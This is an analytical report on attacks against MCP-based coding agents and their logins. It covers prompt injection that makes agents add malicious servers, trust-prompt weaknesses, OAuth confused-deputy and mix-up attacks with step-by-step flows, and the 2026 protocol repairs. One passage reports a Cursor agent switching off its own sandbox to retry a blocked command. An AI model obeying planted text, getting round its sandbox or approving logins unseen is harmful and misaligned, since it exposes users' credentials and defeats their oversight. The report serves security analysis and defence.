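Hosts commonly keep their list of servers in a settings file on the user's machine. An agent that can edit files can edit that one too, unless the host prevents it. An attacker who gets text in front of the model can try to make the agent add a malicious server to the list. If the host loads the new entry without asking, the server is installed without the user's approval, and it stays installed after the current task because the entry remains in the file.

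CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), a flaw in Cursor, followed this route. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) reported that a single planted prompt could silently rewrite Cursor's list of MCP servers and run the attacker's commands. Abu's colleagues at Aim Labs told The Hacker News (2025) that the prompt could arrive through a connected server that fetches outside data. The ticket would also be hostile text delivered by a legitimate server.

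Cursor's approval process had two gaps. The editor asked the user before the agent changed an existing settings file of this kind, but not before it created a new one, according to *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), a vulnerability record published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Aim Labs also found that suggested changes were saved to disk and took effect before the user accepted them, SecurityWeek reports. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released on July 29, 2025, according to Abu, though the vulnerability record lists the fixed version as 1.3.9.

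A related flaw in Cursor, MCPoison, concerned servers that the user had already approved. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* explains that Cursor tied the approval to a server's name rather than its configuration. Anyone who could change the configuration, such as a contributor to a shared project, could therefore substitute a malicious command without triggering a new approval. Cursor has fixed this too.

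Windsurf had a similar problem in 2026. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security describes an attack in which the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf fetches the site, it gets different content from what the victim saw, with hidden instructions. The agent then changes its MCP settings without showing the user what will change, and the new server's command runs at once. The user never approves the server, and OX calls the attack "zero-click", though the victim does have to copy the prompt. OX listed this vulnerability as "Reported" and several in other products as patched.

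In October 2026 Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious package on a customer's computer. The researchers traced the instruction to install it to an instruction file in the Downloads folder, where a website can save files without the user's approval. When they ran OpenAI's Codex on the file in an isolated machine, the agent added a server called "project tools" to its own settings before it began the user's task, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). The settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also loaded the attacker's server. The attack worked in more than 90 percent of attempts.

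The file's style may be part of the reason. The file contained 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines, whereas Help Net Security reports that Codex refused a short request to install a package. Ye and colleagues also found that style had a large effect on whether planted text worked. But as with Claude Code, the text came from a type of file that the agent is built to follow.

The Cursor, Windsurf and Codex attacks added a local server. An attacker who can run commands on the user's machine has little need for a login at M, because they can look for stored keys and tokens directly. These attacks still matter to the login chain because a host's settings can also list remote servers, as Cursor's installation links show. If a sentence in a ticket led the agent to add M to those settings, the entry would look like the user's own choice, so the host would connect to M.

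### OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026 OX Security argued that many such cases shared one cause in the design of MCP. Anthropic's MCP software kits let a host start a local server by running a command from its configuration. The kits run whatever command they receive, and if it doesn't start a server, the host gets an error only after the command has run.

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX first noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, and traced it to Anthropic's own code. OX says it ran commands on six live services and sent vendors more than 30 reports. It estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, but it sells protection against these attacks and so has an interest in a high estimate.

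OX proposed requiring developers to specify in advance which commands may run, or at least to switch on a setting whose name warns them of the danger. Either change in Anthropic's kits would reach every product built on them. OX's researchers argue that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix the problem.

Anthropic declined. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes it as saying that running a command is an explicit part of how local servers work and that the kits' design is a secure default. Anthropic told OX that the issue with changes to settings files was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Cursor similarly answered that the user must accept the edit. Google called the behaviour of its Gemini CLI a known issue and planned no early fix. Anthropic later updated its security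 policy to advise caution with local servers, and said that developers were responsible for securing the code.

Anthropic has a reasonable case on the kits, because a local server is a program and a host can't start a program without running a command. Many of the flaws OX reported arose because a product let strangers fill in that command through a web page, which is a mistake in the product. OX's own results also show the limits of its first proposal. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already allowed only certain commands, but OX got round this by passing a forbidden command as an argument to an allowed one.

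OX's second proposal, a setting with an alarming name, is harder to dismiss because it would take little work to add and would warn a developer who hadn't thought about the risk. Anthropic may not have been free to change the protocol alone, since it had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but it could still have proposed a change.

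Neither proposal would keep M out. A settings entry for a remote server needs only a web address, so there would be no command to check. Anthropic's claim about permission is the part of the dispute that matters for the ticket.

### How explicit the permission is

Anthropic's answer holds only if a person sees the change to the settings and can refuse it. Until it was fixed in 2025, Cursor didn't meet that condition because it let the agent create a settings file without approval. Windsurf didn't meet it in 2026. The security company Check Point found that a flaw in Claude Code let a project's configuration file start a malicious MCP server without a warning. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. According to Forkast, three research teams found that different coding assistants, including Amazon Q Developer, loaded servers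 from a project's files before asking the developer for consent.

Most of these are bugs, and Anthropic could fairly reply that vendors should fix them. OX concedes that every assistant it found affected, except Windsurf, asked the user to take at least one action. But it adds in its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* that this approval may come "without the user knowing the contents and intent" of the file.

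Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes how the security company Adversa AI tested the approval prompts in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four tools read a list of servers from files inside a project and start those servers once the user trusts the folder. Whoever wrote the project can therefore add a server without manipulating the model. In every tool the default answer was to trust the folder, so pressing Enter was enough to start the servers.

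The wording of the prompt varied. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor CLI mentioned MCP only in general terms, and Copilot CLI didn't mention it at all. Claude Code asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it. An earlier version of its dialog warned that the project could run code through MCP and offered to open the folder with MCP disabled, an option Anthropic later removed. A user who presses Enter at the current prompt has given permission, but hardly explicit permission for a server that the prompt doesn't mention.

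Permission given for one purpose can also be used for another, much as happened with Hardy's compiler. Codex follows an instruction file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. If a user once asked Codex to rename some downloaded photos, it will also follow any instruction file that a website later saves in that folder.

Gal Weizman of Forever Security objects that an assistant is useless in a folder it doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", as he told Help Net Security. His company had reported the flaw that exposed local files, but Anthropic and Microsoft both rejected the report, citing the trust prompt. Forever Security sells a remedy, but Embrace The Red, which considers human approval the best available protection against prompt injection, also thinks frequent dialogs train people to click through them.

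Agents can weaken the remaining safeguards too. In one of Forever Security's tests, a web page hid a command for Cursor's agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and the user approved it with a single keypress. Cursor's sandbox, which limits what commands can do, then blocked it. The agent decided on its own to switch the sandbox off and try again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on October 1, 2026.

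Forever Security doesn't expect a patch for the planted instruction files. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security thinks the agents are working as designed, like a browser displaying a fraudulent page. The vendors take a similar position, but the researchers conclude that defences designed for a human user fail once an agent takes the human's place.

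On a build server, which tests and packages code automatically, there may be nobody to answer a trust dialog. Anthropic publishes an add-on that runs Claude Code on GitHub's build service, and Help Net Security reports that the dialog never appears there because the agent has no terminal to show it in. An outsider can propose a code change that includes a malicious project file. When the build runs on that change, the server specified in the file starts with access to whatever credentials the build machine can reach. Adversa AI published a working demonstration that sent the machine's environment variables, where build systems often keep credentials, to a server Adversa chose.

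## Logins that complete without a person's decision, 2025 and 2026

After an agent has picked a server, the user may still get up to three chances to stop it. The user may have to approve the tool call in the host, sign in at the authorization server, and then grant access on a consent screen. Each step usually appears as a box with a button in the middle of a task, so users can easily confuse them, but they have different effects. Approving a tool call lets the host send a request to a server. Signing in identifies the user to H but gives no program any rights. Consent lets a particular program use the account, so it is the approval that protects the documents at H.

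A login can finish without the user answering any of these questions during it. H may skip its screens because the user approved something earlier, the agent's software may run the login without adding a question of its own, or there may be no user around to ask.

### Two logins behind one client ID

When MCP arrived, its clients expected to register on the spot. This was a problem for companies that already had an authorization server, because few of those servers allow it. Only 27 of the 660 that Obsidian Security tested did, according to the security company's *When MCP Meets OAuth*.

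Many companies worked around this with a proxy, which MCP's documents associate with the confused deputy problem. The proxy acts as an authorization server for the agents' clients and as a single ordinary client of the company's real authorization server. If H had built its tool server this way, a legitimate login would work as follows.

1. The proxy's operator registers once with H's authorization server, by hand, and gets one fixed client ID.
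2. The user's client registers with the proxy, gets an ID of its own and opens the browser at the proxy.
3. The proxy sends the browser on to H with the fixed ID, and keeps a note of which client is waiting.
4. The user signs in at H and approves. H returns a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token for H.
5. The proxy makes up a second code and sends the browser back to the user's client with it. The client exchanges this code for a token for the proxy.

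The client then calls the proxy with one token, and the proxy calls H with the other. This follows the rule against passing tokens along. But H receives the same client ID no matter which client is using the proxy, and many authorization servers store a record of which client IDs a user has approved.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes how an attacker can exploit a proxy that uses one fixed client ID with a third-party authorization server. The user has already connected a legitimate client through the proxy, so the authorization server has stored their consent for that ID, for instance in a browser cookie.

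1. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a redirect address that they control.
2. They build a login link for that client and get the user to open it.
3. The proxy sends the user's browser to H with the fixed ID.
4. H finds the stored consent, skips the screen and returns a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy sends its own code to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the proxy as the user.

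H applied a stored decision about the proxy to a client the user has never heard of. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker's client began the login and holds the code verifier. Audience binding doesn't help either, because the attacker uses the token where it is valid.

The attack needs four things: the shared ID, open registration at the proxy, a provider that stores users' consent, and a proxy that has no consent step of its own for each client. The last is the easiest to change, and MCP now requires proxies to include that step.

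### Three rounds of repairs

FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, had a confused deputy flaw that allowed account takeover until version 2.13.0 fixed it in October 2025. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) uses the example of a server that signs users in through Microsoft's Entra ID. Because Entra ID has no dynamic registration, the server lists itself as its own authorization server. Miggo, which keeps a vulnerability database, traces the flaw to a function that sent the browser straight to the sign-in provider without checking that the user had agreed to the client. If a user with a live session opened the attacker's link, the login completed without any further action.

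The obvious fix is for the proxy to show a consent screen before the browser goes on to H. Obsidian Security found a way to bypass that too. The attacker starts a login for their own client and approves it on the proxy's screen, in their own browser. The proxy answers with a redirect to H. Instead of following it, the attacker sends the address to the victim, whose browser starts at H and so skips the proxy's consent screen. H finds the stored consent and returns a code. The proxy matches the login to the attacker's earlier approval and sends its own code to the attacker.

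This attack worked against the payment company Square, whose tool server did have a consent screen. One click by a user who had already connected to the server gave the attacker access to their merchant profile, transaction history and bank account details. Square's first fix limited the redirect addresses that new clients could register, but the attack still worked through clients registered before the change.

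A second company, which Obsidian doesn't name, had no consent step anywhere. Its authorization server treated the proxy as a trusted client and had consent switched off. The proxy also put the final redirect address inside the "state" value in the link, where an attacker could rewrite it, so the attacker didn't have to register a client. The returned token contained the victim's username and access key, which worked directly on the company's internal systems. Obsidian reported its cases in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September.

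To stop the copied-link attack, the proxy has to check that the browser finishing the login is the one in which somebody pressed "approve". It sets a cookie in that browser after the approval and looks for the cookie when a browser returns from H. If the proxy sets the cookie before the user approves, an attacker can use a crafted link to get past the approval screen.

Even the cookie can fail if an attacker plants their own in the victim's browser, which is possible from a hijacked subdomain of the same site. Obsidian demonstrated this attack on the MCP server of the website builder Wix, but it simulated the hijacked subdomain on its own machine, so the test doesn't establish that a real one could be hijacked. Giving the cookie a name that begins with "__Host-" prevents the attack by tying the cookie to one exact host.

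MCP's maintainers added explicit guidance on these risks on November 25, 2025. Four months later, FastMCP published a second advisory, for the copied-link attack. GitHub's *Missing Consent Verification in OAuth Proxy Callback Facilitates Confused Deputy Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that FastMCP accepted any valid pair of state value and code, whichever browser delivered it. Its developers had evidently added a consent screen without tying it to a browser. The reporter confirmed the attack only with GitHub as the sign-in provider, but concluded from the source code that it would work with every provider that can skip consent. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw.

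Cloudflare's library for building authorization servers had a simpler mistake in 2025. When a login began, the library didn't check that the redirect address belonged to the client, so an attacker could use a legitimate client's ID with their own redirect address. GitLab's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025) repeats the library author's admission of having known about the requirement, thought about it a lot and then forgotten to write the check. The attack worked only if the application built on the library automatically approved clients that the victim had authorized before, according to the vulnerability database OSV, which adds that many applications do.

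### When an agent opens the link

In all these cases the tool server is legitimate, and the attacker runs the client and lures a person into opening a link. In the ticket example, the attacker instead runs the server, M, and the client belongs to the user. The cases therefore show that a real login can complete without a person's consent, but not that planted text can cause such a login.

An agent that opens links could supply the missing click. The ticket might contain a login link for the attacker's client at H's proxy. If the agent fetches the link with a plain web tool, there is no session, so H harmlessly returns a sign-in page. If the agent works in the browser where the user is signed in to H, the request carries the user's cookies, and H can't distinguish it from a real click. At an unrepaired proxy, the attacker would then have a code, even though the user only asked for a summary.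 Whether the agent uses the user's signed-in browser may therefore matter more here than how susceptible the model is to prompt injection.

The repairs work fairly well against this. A copied link fails at a repaired proxy no matter who opens it, because the browser lacks the cookie. A link to the start of the login opens the proxy's consent screen, and the attack stops there unless the agent also presses the consent button.

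Some attacks need only a page visit. *Two Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s MCP SDK Enable OAuth Token Theft* (Waizel, Aviv and colleagues, 2025) describes the security company Cato Networks' test of version 1.10.1 of Anthropic's software kit. By default, the kit's login endpoints accepted requests from any website, and a client could register any redirect address. A developer who was signed in at work opened the researchers' page, which registered a client, ran the login and collected a token with read and write access to the developer's code on Bitbucket, a code hosting service. The researchers call the sequence automatic, but they also list a step in which the victim "unknowingly grants authorization", so the developer may have had to click.

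Anthropic replied in September 2025 that the findings matched the confused deputy problem described in MCP's own documents, and that it was working on clearer guidance and better defaults. Cato also imagines the stolen token leading to malicious software updates with a valid signature. That is plausible where builds are automatic, but the demonstration ended at the code repository. For an agent that browses, visiting a page is a routine step, and a user who approves it has no reason to think about a login.

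### Flaws at 119 honest servers

In a study of live remote servers, Zhou and colleagues found that roughly two in five require no authentication, so there is no login for a person to approve. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database that let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

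The login tests covered 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth. Only 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, and the others were excluded because they would have needed setting up by hand. Of those 1,118, the tests left out 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out not to require a login, and 573 that couldn't be tested, mostly because of company access controls. They also left out seven servers that sent the browser back to the client immediately, without any user interaction.

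The seven servers are the study's closest measure of automatic approval. They are one in eighteen of the 126 servers that passed the other filters. The researchers excluded them as anomalies because their login was not a complete OAuth flow, so the figure provides little evidence of what an attacker could have reached through them.

Each of the 119 had at least one flaw. The paper reports 325 flaws in total, though its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

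| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| A client can leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 |
| A login can use a redirect address that the client didn't register | 28 |
| The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 |
| A proxy uses PKCE with the client but not with the provider | 12 |
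| A proxy accepts an altered return address inside the state value | 7 |
| A client can redeem the same code twice | 6 |
| The state value is missing or predictable | 3 |

The flaw in the first row matters most for the proxy attack because it gives the attacker their client. The row's figure probably overstates how common the flaw is among OAuth servers in general, since the researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration, where it typically occurs. But almost none of the servers they tested restricted the addresses, and seven of the nine official vulnerability numbers the researchers obtained were for this flaw.

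One document management server had two flaws that an attacker could combine. It accepted changed redirect addresses and logins without PKCE, so the attacker could remove the PKCE hash from the link, have the code sent to their own address and redeem it without a verifier.

The researchers call the omission in the third row "consent page bypass", although a consent page may still appear. If one does, it doesn't show where the code is going, which is the one item that would reveal the attack, so even a user who reads every word can't make an informed decision. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires authorization servers to display the host name of the redirect address clearly, and recommends an extra warning when the address is on the user's own machine, where another program could be listening.

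These results show how well services like H protect their users from hostile clients, but they don't measure M. The study assumes that the tool server, the authorization server and the user's device are honest, and that the attacker can only send web requests, set up web pages and lure people to links.

### What the agent's software adds

In an interactive login, client software passes the authorization server's link to a browser and picks up the code when the browser returns. Neither step involves a decision, and the person takes part only between them, on pages that the authorization server provides.

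Model Context Protocol doesn't guarantee that a link opens in a browser. Its guidance refers to links that clients "open in browsers or handle programmatically", so a developer can have a program follow the link. If the program has no session at H, it stops at the sign-in page. If it has a signed-in user's cookies, it reaches the consent screen, or receives a code if H has stored the user's consent.

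The sample code in Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* shows how a login flow can skip its screens one at a time. The authorization server sends the browser to a login page if no user is signed in, and otherwise goes straight to consent. The library also has a function that checks whether the user has already approved the same request. A service that uses this to skip the consent page can complete a login for a signed-in returning user without showing either page, though the user might notice a browser tab open and close.

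After a login, the client can't tell whether the user studied the consent page or never saw it. It gets a code, its own state value and perhaps the issuer, and these look the same either way. A host that wants a person to decide on each login must therefore ask the user before it opens the link, rather than rely on the authorization server to ask.

The attacker may own M's authorization server, and would then decide whether the user sees a page. That server can return a code immediately, as the seven excluded servers apparently did. The client exchanges the code for a valid token for M, and every check passes. The agent is now connected to M, and if the host didn't ask the user about the connection, the user had no chance to object.

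### Nobody at the keyboard

Browser logins don't work for agents that run overnight, on a build server or whenever an email arrives, because there may be no one there to complete them. The first version of MCP's login rules mentioned client credentials, an OAuth method for this situation, but later revisions dropped it. In July 2025, McAdams proposed restoring it in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, and the method is now an official extension.

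*OAuth Client Credentials*, a Model Context Protocol extension, describes two ways for an application to log in without a person's decision. In the simpler one, the client sends its ID and a secret to the authorization server's token endpoint and gets an access token back, with no redirect, authorization code or consent screen. The extension's documentation warns that anyone who obtains the secret can silently log in as the application until the operator replaces the secret.

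In the recommended version, the client keeps a private key and sends a short signed statement, called an assertion, that names the client and the intended authorization server and states when it was signed and when it expires. The authorization server checks the signature with the client's public key. Because the assertion names one authorization server, a copy made out to M's cannot be used at H's. A secret has no such limit, so it matters a great deal where the client sends it. The documentation's sample code specifies the expected authorization server in advance, and the client refuses to give its credentials to any other that a tool server might name.

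According to Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, the official Python kit has ready-made components for secrets, assertions and a related type of grant. In FastMCP's client, the developer supplies a function that receives the issuer's address and returns a signed assertion. The software calls that function where an interactive login would wait for a person. Any check on whether the login should happen must therefore already be in the developer's code, and a function that signs every request has no such check.

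These tokens represent an application, not a particular user. An agent that processes tickets for a whole company might hold one with access to everybody's documents, because an operator set its permissions long before the ticket arrived. If planted text misleads the agent, it is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, which used its operator's authority to write to a file that a user had named.

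For now, this mainly concerns agents that companies build themselves. When Zuplo, which sells API management software, checked in July 2026, no client on MCP's official list supported the extension, and according to their documentation, neither ChatGPT nor Claude supported logins of this kind. Zuplo points out that a developer can get the same result by fetching a token separately and attaching it to each request.

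Refresh tokens are a much more ordinary way for access to continue without a new decision from the user. A client can receive one with its access token at the first login, and use it to get a new access token when the old one expires. When a client reaches a provider through a proxy, the client renews its token with the proxy, and the proxy renews its own with the provider. Cloudflare advises developers to renew the provider's token whenever the client renews its own, and to refuse the client if the provider has withdrawn access. Otherwise, a user could revoke the proxy's access at the provider while the client's login to the proxy still looked valid.

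In their test, Waizel and colleagues obtained a refresh token along with the access token. An attacker with a refresh token doesn't need to lure the victim again when the access token expires.

### The case for asking less often

According to GitHub's advisory on FastMCP, skipping the consent page is not in itself a flaw at the provider, since many providers legitimately skip it for their own applications and for clients that the user has already approved with the same permissions. For those approved clients, asking again would give the user nothing new to consider.

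Frequent approval prompts can also lead people to approve with less thought, a concern Embrace The Red raises as approval fatigue. Obsidian Security notes that some proxies show a generic prompt without the client's name or redirect address, which trains users to approve blindly. Fixing a proxy by adding such a prompt therefore provides very little protection.

The Model Context Protocol project also argues that making employees authorize each tool server separately creates friction for companies and bypasses controls they already have. Its alternative is an extension that lets a company's own sign-in service control which servers employees may use. A person still makes the decision, but now an administrator makes it in advance for everyone. This could be an improvement in the ticket example, because an administrator has no reason to approve M and isn't waiting for a summary.

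Another approach, described in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), is a standard called CIBA. The agent contacts the sign-in service directly, and the service sends a prompt to a device the user registered earlier, such as a phone. The prompt doesn't go through the agent's browser, so cookies stored there can't be used to approve the login without the user. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can scale to the number of actions agents take. That is a strong objection to prompting the user for every action, but a weaker one to prompting only for the first login at an unfamiliar server, which should be rare.

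These cases suggest that a service can reasonably remember a user's consent, but that doing so is dangerous if it records too little about what the user approved. In the proxy attack, H records only that the user approved the proxy. Cursor made a similar mistake when it tied approval to a server's name and ignored the server's configuration. Cloudflare's library still supports remembered consent, but it matches the client, the redirect address and the permissions, so an attacker's new client would trigger a new consent prompt.

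Even an exact record of the user's past approvals doesn't stop a mix-up attack, because M passes on the real ID and redirect address of the user's own client. M also writes the list of permissions and can request ones the user has approved before. The request then matches the record, so H skips the approval screen that might have alerted a watchful user.

The table compares the flows by the approvals they require. "Earlier" means that the user decided once, possibly for another purpose.

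| Flow | Tool call | Sign-in | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First login at H | Host may ask | Fresh | Fresh |
| Later login at H, with a live session and remembered consent | Host may ask | Earlier | Earlier |
| Attacker's link through an unrepaired proxy | None, as the attacker runs the client | Earlier | Earlier, for a different client |
| Login at M's own authorization server | Host may ask | Only if M asks | Only if M asks |
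| Refresh token | Host may ask | Earlier | Earlier |
| Client secret or signed assertion | Often nobody to ask | None | None; an operator set the permissions |
| Company-managed access | Host may ask | At the company's sign-in service | An administrator, in advance |
| Prompt on a second device | Host may ask | Earlier, when the user registered the device | Fresh |

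## Malicious servers that misdirect a login, and the repairs of 2026

In the ticket example, the agent has now connected to M, and M has returned a 401. The client then queries M to find out where to log in. M's responses determine which consent page the user sees and which server receives the authorization code, and the page and the server can belong to different companies.

### Login documents that the attacker writes

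A client reads two documents to learn where to log in. One is from the tool server and identifies an authorization server, and the other is that authorization server's own metadata, which describes the server.

M can name itself as its own authorization server, which lets the attacker write both documents. In the metadata, the attacker can list H's real consent page next to their own token endpoint. The user then signs in on H's genuine page, and the client sends the resulting code to M. This is the mix-up attack with one step fewer than the 2016 version, because the client opens H's page without a redirect from M.

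PKCE doesn't help here either, because M's operator can claim support for it in the metadata, and the client later sends M the code verifier along with the code.

Felix Billières, a penetration tester who writes as Elliot Belt, described this form of the attack in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* in early 2026.

1. The client sends an ordinary request to the malicious tool server and gets a 401.
2. The client asks which authorization server to use, and the malicious server names itself.
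3. The client fetches the metadata. It gives the attacker's addresses for registration and for tokens, but a real provider's address for the consent page.
4. The client registers with the attacker and gets a client ID and a secret from them.
5. The client opens the provider's page. The user signs in, and the provider returns a code to the client.
6. The client sends the code, the code verifier, the ID and the secret to the attacker's token endpoint.

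Belt traced this to three checks missing from MCP's Python software kit. The kit didn't compare the issuer in the metadata with the address it had fetched the metadata from, although RFC 8414, the standard for these documents, requires this. It also didn't check that the listed endpoints were on the issuer's domain, or that the authorization server had any connection with the tool server.

Belt reported the problem to Anthropic, which closed the report as a duplicate because a public request to make the "iss" check mandatory already covered the underlying issue. Belt says Anthropic confirmed that the analysis was accurate and the attack viable, but there was no patch when he published.

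### What Belt's test left open

Belt's demonstration consists of a malicious server and a client program that replays the kit's login using the kit's own parsing functions. The client completed every step, and the attacker's server logged everything it sent. However, every address in the test metadata pointed to the attacker's server, including the address of the consent page. According to a comment in the code, a real provider's page could be used there instead. The demonstration therefore shows that the kit would have sent credentials to whatever address the metadata listed, but no real provider issued a code, and nobody exchanged such a code for a token.

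Belt's first proposed repair is to compare the issuer with the address that supplied the metadata. The malicious metadata from his own test would pass this check, because it came from the attacker's address and correctly listed that address as the issuer.

He also suggests requiring all endpoints to be on the issuer's domain. This rule would catch a document that combines H's consent page with M's token endpoint, but the attacker could evade it by listing a consent page at M that redirects the browser to H. The rule would also reject some honest providers, such as Google, whose consent page and token endpoint are on different domains.

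Belt's remaining proposal, a mandatory "iss" check, would catch both versions of the attack. If H includes its issuer in the response, the client can detect that the response came from H even though the client started the login at M.

### Which client ID would H accept?

H checks the client ID and the redirect address before it shows a consent screen. In Belt's test the attacker's server assigned the ID. If the server had made that ID up, H would have no record of it and would presumably show an error. The attack works against H only if the client presents an ID that H accepts, and how hard this is to arrange depends on how the client registers. According to Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers* (2026), clients first try an ID they already have, then a Client ID Metadata Document, then dynamic registration.

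If the client's developer registered with H in advance, H will accept the client's ID and redirect address. But the client might not use that ID in a login at M. A careful client stores the ID under H's issuer, so it finds no ID for M. A client that doesn't tie the ID to an issuer uses it with whatever authorization server the tool server names, and if it has a secret at H, it sends M that secret too.

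M may also be able to get a careful client to use the right ID. Client IDs are public, so M can offer dynamic registration and return the ID the client already has at H. The attacker still lacks the client's secret, so if H requires it, the attacker has to redeem the code through their own login, as in the older attack on websites.

A Client ID Metadata Document makes this attack easier because the client's ID is the same at every authorization server. If H supports these documents, it fetches the client's document, finds the redirect address in it and accepts the request. H may accept documents only from domains it trusts, but this client is genuine and would pass that check. The client also has no shared secret with H, so unless it signs its requests, the attacker needs only the code and the code verifier. H may also have a record that the user approved this client before and skip the consent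 screen.

With dynamic registration, H must have issued the ID. M can forward the client's registration request to H and return the ID that H assigns, or it can list H's registration address in the metadata. Both methods require H to let anyone register, which few company authorization servers do. H also has no stored consent for a new ID, so it should show the user a consent screen. Open registration carries other risks. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* (2026) reports that the security firm Salt Labs found weaknesses at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service that could have led to account takeovers.

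MCP's preference for Client ID Metadata Documents is reasonable, given the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found in open registration. However, this attack requires the least work from the attacker when the preferred method is used.

The link that the client opens may still expose M, because it names M as the tool server. If H supports audience binding, it can refuse a request for a server it doesn't know, or issue a token valid only at M. An attacker can avoid this by redirecting the browser through a page at M that rewrites the link. The attacker also writes the later request that exchanges the code, so they can name H's tool server in both the link and that request.

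### Why MCP suits the mix-up attack

The old objection to the mix-up attack, that few clients deal with authorization servers an attacker can supply, doesn't hold for MCP.

Lauber, a product manager for identity at Microsoft, facilitated the MCP working group on the problem. In *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, she gives three reasons why the attack matters more in MCP than in ordinary OAuth. First, more clients deal with more authorization servers. Second, she argues that AI has increased phishing attempts. Third, clients often don't know in advance which authorization servers they will deal with, and vice versa.

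This last reason seems the strongest. An MCP client needs only a tool server's address and finds out the rest during the login, so no developer is there to notice that a provider looks odd. If the address came from a ticket, the user may not have chosen the server either.

In Lauber's example, a smart-home client connects to a server for pet data, which accepts logins from two authorization servers. The honest one belongs to a guinea pig and the other to a cat. The user starts a login with the cat's server, which redirects them to the guinea pig's consent page. The client later sends the authorization code to the cat's server, which exchanges it for a token and passes the token back.

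Nobody notices because the login appears to work. The guinea pig's server receives a valid request, the client completes the only login it was waiting for, and the user gets the expected data. In the ticket example, M could likewise use the stolen token to fetch a real document from H and return it as the report, so the agent would finish its summary and the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

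Lauber's slides also show how the cat's server got onto the list. The attacker gives it a name that looks like the guinea pig's, with the digit 1 in place of the letter i, and the user picks it. The ticket example doesn't need this trick, because M's own document names the authorization server.

### The login rules of July 2026

In March, Lauber (2026) proposed SEP-2468, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, which became part of the Model Context Protocol revision of July 28, 2026. The protocol's security requirements now describe mix-up attacks and refer clients to a mandatory check of the authorization response.

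SEP-2468 adds the "iss" check from RFC 9207 to MCP. Clients must check "iss" whenever a response contains it. Authorization servers *should* send it, including in error responses, but don't have to.

The proposal leaves sending "iss" optional for servers because many don't do it yet. A later revision may make it compulsory, and according to Lauber's slides, servers should "eventually" have to send it. For now, if H leaves it out, a client has nothing to compare.

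The other standard defence, a separate redirect address for each authorization server, doesn't fit MCP well. A Client ID Metadata Document is a fixed file, so it can't list an address for every authorization server the client might meet. Dynamic registration could provide separate addresses, but Lauber considers it too troublesome to run for a security feature to rely on. Registering in advance makes separate addresses easy to provide, but prevents the client from making unplanned connections. A client that uses a metadata document therefore has neither standard defence when the honest provider doesn't send "iss".

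RFC 9207 recommends that clients discard a response containing "iss" if the server never announced support for it, but SEP-2468 has the client compare the value with the recorded issuer anyway. Lauber reasons that servers often begin to send "iss" before anyone updates their metadata, and that discarding those responses would break legitimate logins without making anyone safer. Her argument is convincing as long as the recorded issuer is correct. She says the recorded issuer always comes from metadata that the client has already checked against RFC 8414, but a client that skips that check may compare "iss" with an issuer the attacker chose.

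SEP-2468 was one of six changes to the login rules in the July revision. The security vendor Tigera, in *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, lists the others as credential binding, a declaration of the client's type, and clean-ups to the rules on refresh tokens, permissions and discovery. Credential binding matters most here because a client that ties its credentials to the service that issued them won't offer H's secret to M. Under the declaration rule, clients that register dynamically must state whether they are native or web applications. Duende Software (2026), which makes authorization server software, says this lets a server check redirect addresses more precisely.

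Some developers have to add "iss" themselves and may not know it. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for its TypeScript kit, the kit adds "iss" to a server's response only if the server redirects the browser in one particular way. If the final redirect comes after a separate consent page, the developer has to add the value by hand. Servers that followed the advice to add a consent page are therefore among the most likely to omit it. If a server omits "iss" but still announces support for it, up-to-date clients will refuse its logins, which is a safe failure.

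On the client's side, the host has to pass "iss" from the browser's response to the kit, or the kit will find the value missing and reject honest logins. The stricter metadata check can also block logins to providers that publish the wrong issuer by mistake. The second version of the TypeScript kit, in beta, makes this check by default but has a setting to turn it off. Model Context Protocol describes turning it off as weakening security, but a developer whose users can't log in to one badly configured provider would be tempted to do it.

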